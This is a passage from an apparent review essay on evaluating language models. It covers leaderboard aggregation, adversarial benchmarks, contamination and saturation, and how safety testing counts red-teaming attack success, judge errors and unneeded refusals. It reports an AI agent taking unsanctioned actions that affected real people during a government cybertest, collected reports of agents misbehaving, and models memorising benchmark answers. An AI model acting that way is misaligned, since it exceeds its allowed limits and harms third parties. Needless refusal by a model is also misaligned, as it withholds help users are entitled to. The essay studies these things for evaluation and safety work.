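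The success rate depended on the metrics. With three accuracy metrics, majority voting always worked, but all three were versions of exact match that differed in how strictly they treated extra text and formatting, so their rankings could hardly differ. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, it worked 80.84% of the time. Most of the sets of models were random groups of three to five, and larger sets were less likely to fit the patterns. The results are good evidence that combined rankings are sometimes possible despite Arrow's theorem, but they are less useful for ranking 60 models by accuracy, speed and fairness together.

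For the remaining cases, they suggest looking for one model that beats every other. If there isn't one, testers can publish a shortlist, the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a platform for sharing machine-learning data and results, 40 gave a full ranking, 21 others had a clear winner and 18 had a shortlist. A shortlist doesn't show which of its members is best, and a user can choose the most accurate or the cheapest.

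### Letting users set the weights

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) applies the economic idea of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a product, to people who use models. To someone building an application, a slightly more accurate model is slightly more useful, and a slow or expensive one is less useful. On an ordinary leaderboard, though, extra accuracy counts only if it moves a model up a place, and speed and expense don't count at all.

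Leaderboard rankings affect what developers build. Suppose the simplest model for a task gets 78%, a somewhat larger one gets 81% and the leader gets 92%. A small, cheap model that gets 85% could be very useful, but building it would not put a developer at the top of the leaderboard. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that no ranking can satisfy everyone. They want leaderboards to require figures such as model size, speed and energy use, and to let users choose their own weights for the ranking or filter out models that don't meet their needs.

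Dynabench, the adversarial platform, adopted much of this a year later. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a leaderboard that measures accuracy, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. To measure fairness and robustness, the software makes small changes to the input, such as replacing "he" with "they" or adding a typo, and counts how often the model's answer stays the same. A formula combines the five results into a single number, the Dynascore.

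The metrics have different units, so the formula first converts the four metrics other than accuracy into points of accuracy. It turns memory used into memory saved, so that more is always better, and lists the models in order of accuracy. For each pair of neighbours in this list, it divides the difference in the metric by the difference in accuracy, ignoring minus signs. The average of these ratios is the exchange rate. In the sentiment task, for instance, T5 was 2.59 points more accurate than ALBERT, the next model, and used 7.02 GB more memory, a ratio of 2.7 GB per point. Over all six pairs of neighbours, the average is about 2.4 GB per point.

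The table applies this method to T5, a large model, and FastText, a small and much older one, using the published sentiment results and a memory limit of 16 GB.

| Metric | Amount worth one point of accuracy | T5, in accuracy points | FastText, in accuracy points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 point | 73.2 | 53.3 |
| Speed | 1.27 examples per second | 5.6 | 25.5 |
| Memory saved | 2.42 GB | 2.9 | 5.9 |
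| Fairness | 0.54 percentage points | 174.6 | 146.7 |
| Robustness | 1.09 percentage points | 71.8 | 60.6 |

By default, accuracy has a weight of 50% and each of the other metrics 12.5%. These weights give T5 a score of 68.5 and FastText 56.5. (The published scores are both about 0.9 higher, probably because the platform used a higher memory limit.) A user who has to run the model on cheap hardware might instead weight accuracy, speed and memory equally, at a third each. FastText then leads T5 by 28.2 to 27.2. Ma and colleagues show the same reversal on their own leaderboard.

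A weighted average could still mislead the second user, because enough speed can make up for any loss of accuracy, and a model that is 53% accurate may be useless at any speed. The filter that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest would be safer. With it, the user sets a minimum accuracy and chooses the fastest model above it.

The exchange rates are also rather arbitrary. Ma and colleagues interpret them as the rate at which developers trade one quality for another, but the formula also counts pairs of models that involve no trade. RoBERTa was 0.54 points more accurate than T5 on the sentiment task and used 4.92 GB less memory, yet the formula counts this pair as 9.1 GB per point, and the pair supplies more than 60% of the average for memory. Adding a model creates new pairs and changes the rates, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Adding a third model can therefore reverse the Dynascore ranking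 of two others, which cannot happen with a plain mean score.

The default weights also ranked a program that labelled every sentence the same way above FastText, 57.9 to 57.4, although the program was right only 35.9% of the time. It got 100% for fairness and robustness because its answer never changed. HELM's versions of these metrics don't have this flaw, since they measure whether the answer is still right after the input changes.

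Ma and colleagues present the default only as a starting point, and they had good reasons to reject simpler methods. On two of the four tasks, for example, standardising each metric by its spread would have ranked T5 below the program that always gives the same answer, because T5 used so much memory. They also decided against combining the four tasks into one total, because related tasks measure similar abilities and a total would count them more than once.

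### Publishing a table without a total

Testers could instead publish every result without a total. Perlitz and colleagues recommend keeping results separate where possible. HELM doesn't produce a single ranking by accuracy, and Liang and colleagues argue that this correctly reflects the trade-offs between models. A table of separate results lets users see what they would give up by choosing a particular model, and it has no weights that could hide a weakness like TNLG v2's fragile answers.

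But few readers will study 98 results for each of 30 models. They will make their own rankings by averaging the columns, counting first places or looking only at accuracy. Counting first places is also a voting rule, and near-copies of a model hurt it by taking some of its first places. Developers can advertise whichever column suits them. These private rankings are harder to criticise than a published one. Perlitz and colleagues could show that HELM's leader depended on whether Cohere Medium was included only because HELM had published its rule along with its results. Liang and colleagues themselves consider single numbers useful for making decisions, even though such numbers leave a lot out.

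Publishing a total beside the full table is probably better than publishing the table alone, provided that readers can see how easily the ranking changes with the weights. In the comparison of T5 and FastText, T5 leads whenever accuracy gets more than about 37% of the weight and speed and memory split the rest equally. A user can use that threshold to choose between the two models without accepting anyone else's weights.

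## Which kind of test keeps its value, and at what cost

A user who has settled on weights still needs someone to test next year's models with questions that can distinguish between them. Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench knowing that adversarial items cost more than ordinary ones, but they thought the resulting tests might stay hard for longer. They also expected each item to be more useful to researchers, who could use it to train better models.

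### Training on questions that fool a model

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested the claim about training in a randomised trial. They randomly assigned online workers to try to fool BERT, to try to fool a model called ELECTRA, or to write ordinary questions with no model present. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions on the same 10,000 short Wikipedia passages. Workers earned 75 cents for five questions, plus 15 cents for each one that fooled the model, so fooling it all five times doubled their pay.

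The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions per passage. One set contained only questions that had fooled BERT. Another was a random sample of all the questions written by people trying to fool BERT, including their failed attempts. The last was a sample of the ordinary questions. The researchers trained models on each set and tested them on the three adversarial sets from *Beat the AI* and on 12 other question-answering datasets, with subjects ranging from biomedicine to news. The table averages the published scores, which count only answers that match exactly.

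| Training questions | BERT, adversarial tests | BERT, 12 other tests | RoBERTa, adversarial tests | RoBERTa, 12 other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 16.9% | 23.4% | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| All attempts to fool BERT (sample) | 19.5% | 30.2% | 33.5% | 42.6% |
| Ordinary | 17.7% | 33.2% | 24.3% | 43.9% |

Adversarial training raised RoBERTa's scores on adversarial questions by about 9 points but lowered them overall on the 12 other datasets. BERT gained little or nothing on adversarial questions and lost up to 10 points elsewhere, although its scores varied by several points between training runs. One of the 12 other datasets, DROP, was itself adversarial. RoBERTa scored 38.1% on DROP after training on the sample of attempts, compared with 24.4% after training on ordinary questions, so the loss on the remaining 11 was larger than it appears in the table.

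Models did better outside their training material when the researchers kept failed attempts in the training data. Keeping only the questions that fooled the target model skews the set towards whatever is hard for that model. Of 1,130 held-out questions that had fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary ones. Kaushik and colleagues think BERT was probably good at dates, so writers learned to avoid them. Bowman and Dahl worried that tests could be skewed in the same way.

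The researchers also tried adding the new questions to 23,100 existing ones. RoBERTa then averaged 47.7% on the 12 datasets when the added questions were ordinary and 47.0% when they were the sample of adversarial attempts. It averaged 42.2% when they were only the questions that had fooled BERT, so mixing in existing questions hardly reduced the harm from those. Adding adversarial questions therefore did little harm as long as the failed attempts stayed in, but it brought no overall gain on these datasets over adding ordinary ones.

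### Twenty rounds instead of one

One round may be too few, since the method is supposed to work by repeatedly finding new weaknesses. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To make that affordable, they used only ten passages, all from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Workers wrote sentences that either followed from a passage or didn't. One group wrote without a model, another wrote against a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third wrote against one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences, of which about 7,000 passed checks by at least three other people.

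The main test consisted of about 980 new sentences that eight researchers wrote about the same ten passages without using a model. After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences was the most accurate. The benefit of ordinary sentences then levelled off, while adversarial sentences kept helping. After 20 rounds, the model trained on sentences written against the regularly retrained RoBERTa scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences, which must therefore have scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%.

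The adversarial sentences also helped a different model, ALBERT, though by less. It scored 83.1% after training on the ordinary sentences, 84.6% after training on those written against the unchanging model and 85.8% after training on those written against the retrained one. This may be partly because the adversarial sentences contained fewer clues to their labels. A model given only the sentences, without the passages, correctly predicted 75.4% of the labels in the ordinary set and 69.7% in the set written against the retrained model.

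The longer study and the randomised trial mostly agree where they overlap, though their results seem to conflict. Kaushik and colleagues ran one round and found ordinary questions more useful, and ordinary sentences were also ahead in the early rounds of the longer study. Kaushik and colleagues also tested their models on unfamiliar texts, while Wallace and colleagues used the ten passages on which they had trained theirs. When Wallace and colleagues tried MNLI and the word-matching sentences of McCoy and colleagues, the models from all three groups scored about the same, as did the original RoBERTa, which had seen none of the new data.

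Many adversarial rounds can therefore teach a model a lot about a small area. This took about 700 training sentences per passage, and the model still made more than twice as many mistakes as people. Wallace and colleagues hope that using the method on many more passages would produce more general skill. That is possible, but their results outside the ten passages show no sign of it.

### How progress can stall

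*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) uses a mathematical model to explore what more rounds could achieve. It assumes a fixed population of cases, such as all the sentence pairs that matter for a task. Developers train a model that gets at most a small share, ε, of the benchmark's current data wrong. Writers then find all the cases in the population that this model gets wrong. The next version of the benchmark gives equal weight to the original data and to each earlier model's errors, and developers train a new model on it. Finally, all the models vote on every case, and the error rate of the vote measures progress.

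Suppose ε is 1%, the original data match the population, and a perfect model is possible. Model A gets at most 1% of cases wrong. The next benchmark is half original data and half A's errors. Model B gets at most 1% of this mixture wrong, so it gets at most 2% of either half wrong. B therefore repeats at most 2% of A's errors, which is at most 0.02% of all cases.

Model C is tested on a benchmark with three equal parts and can get at most 3% of any part wrong. C and A are both wrong on at most 0.03% of all cases, and C and B on at most 0.06% (3% of 2%). The majority vote is wrong only where at least two models are wrong, so its error rate is at most 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.11%. In general the limit is 11ε², which is much smaller than ε when ε is small.

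With bad luck, further rounds may add nothing. Suppose there are 80,000 equally common cases and every model gets 200 of them wrong. One is the same case every time, and the other 199 are new. The writers find the shared case in every round, but it makes up only 0.5% of each model's errors. A new model can get it wrong again and still have an error rate below 1% on the whole benchmark, so nothing forces developers to fix it. This can go on for 200 rounds. After that, each old set of errors has so little weight in the benchmark that a new model can repeat an entire set and stay within the limit. Any vote among the models also gets the shared case wrong, because every model does.

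The vote's error rate in this example is ε²/8, or one case in 80,000. Shirali and colleagues conclude that three rounds are enough to bring the error down to the order of ε², and that further rounds can't guarantee a lower order. This doesn't prove that progress stops after three rounds. With an ε of 1%, the error rate could still fall from 0.11% to 0.00125%, and real models may not share errors as unfavorably as those in the example. The gains that Wallace and colleagues saw after the fourth round don't contradict the theorem.

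To see how often bad luck occurs, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process with small images and with SNLI. They kept only items that an initial model had got right, so a perfect score was possible. They trained a series of new models, each time giving more weight to the items that earlier ones had got wrong. Even after 20 or more rounds, the vote's error rate stayed above zero. It tended to be higher in runs where the early models' shared errors resembled those in the example (correlations of 0.46 for images and 0.68 for SNLI). The simulations show that stalling can happen naturally, but the networks had at most 120,000 parameters, so the results give little indication of how soon a large language model would stall.

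Unreliable labels cause more trouble. Suppose the labels of 5% of cases are random choices between two answers. Any model will disagree with half of these labels, or 2.5% of all cases. If it makes real errors on at most another 1%, at least 71% of the errors that writers report will come from the randomly labelled cases. After one round, those cases make up at least 38% of the benchmark. Having other people check each item, as in ANLI, should prevent much of this, but the surplus of disputed items that Phang and colleagues found after filtering suggests that it also happens in real tests.

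### A more elaborate design

Shirali and colleagues also propose a hierarchical design with nine rounds in three groups. The three models in a group vote, and the cases that this vote gets wrong become part of the starting data for the next group. A final vote combines the three group votes. The final error is at most 543ε³, again assuming that the original data match the population. With an ε of 1%, this limit is 0.054%, about half the limit for the simple design.

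The advantage holds only if the models are already very accurate. If ε is above about 2%, the guarantee for nine rounds is weaker than the one for three. At 5%, the nine-round guarantee allows an error rate of 6.8%, worse than a single model's. Actual results could be better than these limits, but an organiser would be running three times as many rounds without knowing whether they would help. The groups also have to work one after another, because separate teams might find the same errors. A third level would take 27 rounds, and Shirali and colleagues knew of no real project that had run more than 20.

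The theory generously assumes that writers find every kind of error in proportion to how common it is. If progress can stall even then, better writers are not the solution. The assumption that ε stays the same from round to round is more questionable. Between ANLI's first and second rounds, the target changed from BERT to the stronger RoBERTa. If a better model halves ε, then ε² falls to a quarter of its value without any change to the benchmark. Much of the progress in language models has come from better models and more training data, which the theory leaves out.

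The theory also covers only one use of a benchmark, producing better models. In the example with 80,000 cases, the writers find the shared failure every time, so the process works as a test. A developer who read the list of errors could fix that case directly.

### The price of items and the price of runs

Most of the money for adversarial evaluation goes to paying people. Kiela and colleagues obtained figures from the makers of three inference datasets. Writing and checking an item cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MNLI and $1.00 for ANLI. If every item in ANLI's three rounds cost $1.00, the total was about $170,000, and each confirmed error cost more than $10. Kiela and colleagues expect costs to rise with each round, because writers need more attempts to fool a stronger model.

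Wallace and colleagues also put the cost of an adversarial item at about twice that of an ordinary one, but they still consider it good value because ordinary sentences had stopped helping by the later rounds. The randomised trial by Kaushik and colleagues cost about $50,000 and took seven months, including pilot studies. That is only about 33 cents for each of its 150,000 questions, but other workers checked just a fifth or so of them.

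The main cost of holistic evaluation is running the models. HELM mostly reused existing datasets, so its test items were nearly free. Its 2022 study consisted of 4,939 runs, which required $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours for the others.

When a new model appears, HELM's organisers have to pay to run it on every scenario, but they can reuse the questions and the old models' results. Dynabench's organisers can also run a new model on old rounds quite cheaply. But the main point of their method is to collect questions aimed at the new model, and for those they have to pay writers and checkers again. Without a new round, they have a fixed benchmark that was more expensive to make than an ordinary one.

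Grading a model's answers can cost more than running the model. *MedHELM* (2025), the medical version of HELM, estimated that one update of its leaderboard, with nine models and 35 benchmarks, would cost up to $11,739. Running GPT-4o mini cost at most $39 of this, but the group of language models that judged its answers cost $766. Running GPT-4o, a more expensive model, cost up to $647, and judging its answers cost the same $766. Testing a cheaper model therefore saves money on running it but not on judging its answers.

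Agents are more expensive to test because each task can take many steps. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks of programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. That total is slightly more than HELM paid in fees for its whole 2022 study.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800. An agent combines a model with a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools, so testers may need to test the same model with several scaffolds. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents that type commands into a computer, had results for 101 agents with 23 scaffolds, and each agent had tried 89 tasks five times. Adaptive testing could reduce the number of tasks, but somebody would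 still have to pay to test every new combination of model and scaffold.

### What became of Dynabench and HELM

Dynabench moved from Meta to MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for its tests of AI hardware. When MLCommons formed a working group to develop the platform, Dynabench had more than 1,800 registered users, who had contributed over 500,000 examples. The consortium planned to make it easier to use and to expand it well beyond collecting questions that fool a model, by supporting more types of benchmark. One of the first was to be DataPerf, a competition to improve datasets and the methods for working with them.

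Meta's original code repository for Kiela and colleagues' platform now directs people to a new one at MLCommons. It is unclear whether anyone still collects rounds of adversarial examples there.

HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Volunteers still fix bugs when they have time, and outsiders can contribute notable models and scenarios to the software. The code and leaderboards remain available, but the leaderboards will receive no new evaluations. The policy gives no reason for the change.

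A leaderboard that adds no new models becomes less useful each month to someone choosing among current ones, even if its questions are still good. Researchers can run HELM's software on new models themselves, but according to the policy, parts of it may stop working as companies change their APIs. Companies also withdraw old models, and then nobody can retest them. The published results will remain a useful record, but comparing old and new models will get harder.

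### How three benchmarks have aged

ANLI has lasted longer than GLUE, where the best systems passed the human baseline in little more than a year. In 2020, GPT-3 did barely better than guessing on ANLI when given only a few examples. The table compares newer ANLI results from *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) with results on the ordinary MNLI dataset. The last two columns show how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained after the researchers removed the nouns from the text.

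| Model | MNLI accuracy | ANLI accuracy | Advantage kept without nouns, MNLI | Advantage kept without nouns, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% | 56% | 26% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% | 36% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% | 49% | 25% |

Seven years after ANLI's release, these models' scores on it still differ by up to 14 points. Removing the nouns also takes away more of a model's advantage on ANLI than on MNLI. This suggests that ANLI offers fewer shortcuts, since it's hard to judge whether one sentence follows from another without knowing what either is about. These results are good evidence that writing questions to fool a model made them better as well as harder.

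It is weaker evidence that adversarial tests last longer in general. These three models are not the strongest of late 2026, so ANLI may be closer to saturation than the table suggests. Developers have also had less reason to tune their models for ANLI because few products involve its task, which is also why HELM left it out. A popular adversarial benchmark might have saturated much faster.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code to fix each problem, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and removed the faulty ones. Companies then routinely reported scores on it with new models. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026)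 that it had stopped reporting these scores, and advised others to stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months.

Faulty marking was part of the explanation. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. In another, the tests covered three bugs but the description covered only one.

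The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model had trouble with. But that is still 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If a model can't solve these without inside knowledge, the highest fair score is about 84%, which the best models had nearly reached.

Models' outputs showed prior exposure to some of the problems in *SWE-bench Verified*. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized material. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have given hints, but another model checked the strongest cases for hints. Epoch AI's page on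 the benchmark now labels it "Flawed".

FrontierMath's Tier 4 is a set of 48 extremely hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI made and kept off the public web. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of them in one run. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 98% and described the tier as saturated.

Contamination was a reasonable suspicion, because OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. That is the opposite of what a leak would produce, though the difference is small enough to be chance. GPT-6 Astra's score of 98% leaves room for only about one failure, so it must have solved nearly all the problems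 Epoch AI had withheld. The tier stopped separating leading models because they learned to do the mathematics, which keeping the problems secret could not prevent. This fits Akhtar and colleagues' finding that private test sets saturate too.

### What new questions fix and what more tests fix

New questions would have fixed the contamination of SWE-bench Verified, even if they weren't adversarial. If programmers fix a bug after a model's training has ended, the model can't have memorised the solution, however easy the bug is. This protection lasts only until developers train another model, so organisers have to keep adding questions.

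Once a test is saturated, evaluators need harder questions, since a model that solves 98% of one set will probably do about as well on another set like it. One way to get harder questions is to ask people to find ones the model fails. Paid online workers could do this for ANLI, but probably few people could write a mathematics problem that GPT-6 Astra fails and also be sure of the answer. The cost of another round therefore depends on how rare the necessary expertise is, and a dollar per item may be a poor estimate.

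Neither method fixes faulty marking, and adversarial selection tends to make it worse, as it very likely did in Humanity's Last Exam. Paying for more checks may not fully solve the problem, since SWE-bench Verified still had faulty marking after three reviews of each problem before OpenAI released it.

Testing models on many datasets limits the effect of a single bad dataset. If a leak raises a model's score by 40 points on one of 16 equally weighted scenarios, its average rises by only 2.5 points. But the score on that scenario is still misleading to a user who cares about it, and averaging helps less if many of the datasets have leaked. A wide range of tasks also doesn't keep a benchmark hard. BIG-bench Hard has 23 tasks, and models still saturated it.

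Holistic evaluation is especially good at revealing what a model has lost while improving at something else. If Kaushik and colleagues had tested RoBERTa only on adversarial questions, they would have judged adversarial training a clear success. Testing on the 12 other datasets revealed a new weakness. Another adversarial round might also have revealed it if the question writers had noticed it, but the ordinary questions did so without anyone having to look for it.

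## What each kind of test shows about safety in use

A safety failure can hurt someone even if it happens once in a million conversations, so safety testers have to find rare failures as well as count common ones. Adversarial testing is better for finding rare failures, and a broad test suite is better for counting common ones.

### What a found failure proves

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Those runs show that the model can behave this way, however well it does on other tests.

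The 43 runs are poor evidence of how often the behavior would occur in ordinary use. It occurred in nine of them (21%), but AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. Even for this one exercise, 43 runs are so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The runs also don't show how often customers put the model in a similar situation.

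Wang and colleagues point out that attacks often find failures specific to the target model, which makes the results hard to put on a shared scale. But *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found similar problems in other companies' models, though they were most prominent in Mythos 5.

Collecting failures from real use doesn't show how often AI agents fail either. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has gathered 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, 121 of them rated severe. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

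### What a low average can hide

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, has 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. Suppose each category has 2,000 prompts, and a model gives harmful answers to 5% of the prompts in one category and to none in the others. Its overall failure rate of 0.4% looks reassuring, but the relevant rate for a customer concerned about that category is 5%. A model with the same number of trivial failures spread over all 12 categories would have the same overall rate.

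Testing may miss very rare failures. If a model has a 1 in 8,000 chance of failing on each prompt, it still has about a 5% chance of getting through all 24,000 without a failure. A perfect result can't rule out a failure rate of that size, which would mean 1,250 failures in 10 million similar requests. The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the test prompts, but a determined person may write one that is unlike any of them.

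### Why attempts need a counting rule

Red teaming means deliberately trying to draw unwanted behaviour out of a system. Testers often summarise it as an attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that succeed, but they count attempts in different ways. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

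With a 1% chance per attempt, this gives 63% for 100 attempts. Both figures describe the same model, and a headline could use either.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in published research. One team reported that its new method of attacking a Llama 2 model succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for an older method. For each harmful request, the new method could choose the most promising of 392 responses, while the older method had only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed about 98% of the time with 392 tries, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

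Repeating a request may explain much of the success of more elaborate attack methods too. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 plain requests from another study and put each to a small Llama 2 model 50 times. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a successful attack. The best of the 17 attack methods in the other study had reached 88%, also with about 50 tries per request. A different program judged those results, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a new method should at least beat repetition.

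Testers can't always work out the attack success rate over many attempts from the rate for a single attempt. Suppose model A always fails on 20% of requests and never on the rest, while model B has a 20% chance of failing on each attempt at any request. With one attempt per request, both have an attack success rate of 20%. With 49 attempts, A's rate is still 20%, but B's is almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect when they varied a model's settings. The single-attempt rate mostly stayed near 20%, while the rate over 49 attempts rose as the chances of success became more evenly spread across requests.

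Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers public red-teaming contests, in which people compete to make models misbehave. In one set of results, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. But only 1,179 participants, or 26%, had any success. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 messages would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, and the average participant sent more than 1,200. Either most participants sent far fewer than the average, or success depended heavily on who was attacking which model. This calculation is therefore a poor guide to what any one attacker could do.

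News reports can leave out how successful attacks were counted. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that attacks on one Nvidia model succeeded in "94.3% of 15 attempts", which isn't possible, since 14 successes out of 15 would be 93.3%. The figure probably means that attacks succeeded at least once within 15 attempts in 94.3% of the test cases. If all the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate would be about 17% per attempt.

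### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the rates to estimate quantities that are worth comparing, which rules out comparing results from one attempt with results from 392. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to measure its quantity accurately.

The rate at which a model answers harmful requests is not a valid measure if the supposedly harmful requests are harmless. The 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one to be a clear violation, seven to be borderline and two to be clearly within the rules. A model that answered all ten would look very unsafe in that category, even though it had done little wrong.

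Errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, can also make equally safe models look different. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes that the judge catches) × α + (share of real failures that it wrongly counts) × (1 − α)

Suppose attacks on models A and B both really succeed half the time. The judge detects 76% of the successful attacks on A and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, so A's measured rate is 46%. For B, it detects 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal that its errors created the gap. Judges' errors can differ between models in practice too. An earlier study found that judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful one, but rarely made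 this mistake with other models.

For a very safe model, false alarms can make up most of the measured attack success rate. If 1% of attacks succeed and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly counts 2% of failed attacks as successes, the measured rate is 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the reported successes are false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each method of attack. They don't object to red teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour, because it doesn't depend on a rate.

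### Two standing safety suites

A standing suite avoids some of these problems by putting the same prompts to every model and counting the answers the same way. HELM Safety, a separate leaderboard from HELM's makers, combines existing public benchmarks. These include HarmBench (originally 510 harmful behaviours) and SimpleSafetyTests, which request harmful behaviour; BBQ, which tests for bias; and XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues, 2026) notes that HELM relies mainly on language models to judge the answers, though BBQ's usual metric is accuracy.

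AILuminate is larger than HELM Safety and less public. Contracted suppliers wrote its 24,000 prompts, MLCommons runs the tests privately and keeps some prompts in reserve, and specialised language models judge the answers. Developers have less opportunity to train on these prompts than on the public benchmarks in HELM Safety. However, outsiders have to trust MLCommons about the quality of the prompts, whereas they can inspect HELM Safety's benchmarks themselves.

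MLCommons cites an assessment called BenchRisk, which rates how well benchmarks guard against 57 ways they can fail. AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity, while the median for the 26 benchmarks assessed was 5. MLCommons still expects AILuminate to become less useful over time. In April 2026 it described a system for replacing prompts and said it planned to build the first parts that year.

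The system is designed to use item response theory to identify prompts to retire, such as those that nearly every model passes or that duplicate another prompt. After each change it recalculates the balance of hazards, difficulty and language, and people write new prompts to fill any gaps. The writers will include MLCommons staff, volunteers from member organisations, members of the public with verified identities and hired specialists. All must qualify first, and every prompt will carry a record of who wrote it and why. People will review the cases that are difficult for the judging models. MLCommons cites an estimate that disagreement between evaluators over particular items causes 44% to 61% of the variation in safety measurements.

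This brings much of Dynabench's method into a standard suite, but the new prompts have to suit a balanced test rather than fool a particular model. It also has the same problem that Bowman and Dahl saw in adversarial tests. If MLCommons retires every prompt that current models handle safely, the benchmark can't show whether a later model handles those prompts worse. Keeping a sample of them in every version would help, just as Kiela and colleagues recommend keeping old rounds.

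MLCommons also has agreements with AI companies to let its prompts through, since thousands of dangerous-looking requests would otherwise trigger the companies' abuse detection. These agreements may let a company tell test prompts from customers' requests, in which case outsiders would have to trust that the company handles both in the same way.

### Changing the task

Most safety benchmarks use one kind of task, often a direct question or instruction. To test the effect of changing the task, Gugg and colleagues asked five older models to summarise the harmful material in four benchmarks instead of responding to it. On two of the benchmarks, for every model, at least five times as many items changed from harmless to harmful as from harmful to harmless. HarmBench was the exception, where harmful results fell sharply for two models and changed little for the others.

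Some of the increase is hard to interpret, because an accurate summary of a hateful post will contain hateful ideas. Gugg and colleagues think a well-aligned model should avoid reproducing them, but a moderator who needs to know what the post was about might disagree. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a model that scores low on direct questions is equally safe in a tool that summarises documents.

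Gugg and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the prompts for other subjects, such as finance and sport. The programs that detect harm then flagged fewer answers in most cases, which they attribute to specialised vocabulary. Another possible cause is that the rewriting made some prompts milder, although a second model rated most of the rewrites as good.

### Counting unneeded refusals

A developer can lower almost any rate of harmful answers by making a model refuse more often. Measuring unneeded refusals shows how much help users lose as a result, which can be a lot because most requests are harmless.

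Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. Model A answers 5% of harmful requests and refuses 1% of harmless ones, while model B answers 1% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones. Over a million requests, A gives 50 harmful answers and B gives 10, but A refuses 9,990 harmless requests and B refuses 49,950. B prevents 40 harmful answers but refuses about 40,000 more harmless requests, or about 1,000 for each harmful answer prevented.

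That trade-off might be good if the harmful requests are about biological weapons and terrible if they are about swearing. A test that counts only harmful answers would rank B first in both cases. The harmless test requests also need to look suspicious, as they do in XSTest and on Wang and colleagues' refusal scale, because nearly every model will answer an obviously harmless request, such as one for a soup recipe.

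### Gray Swan's table of cheating agents

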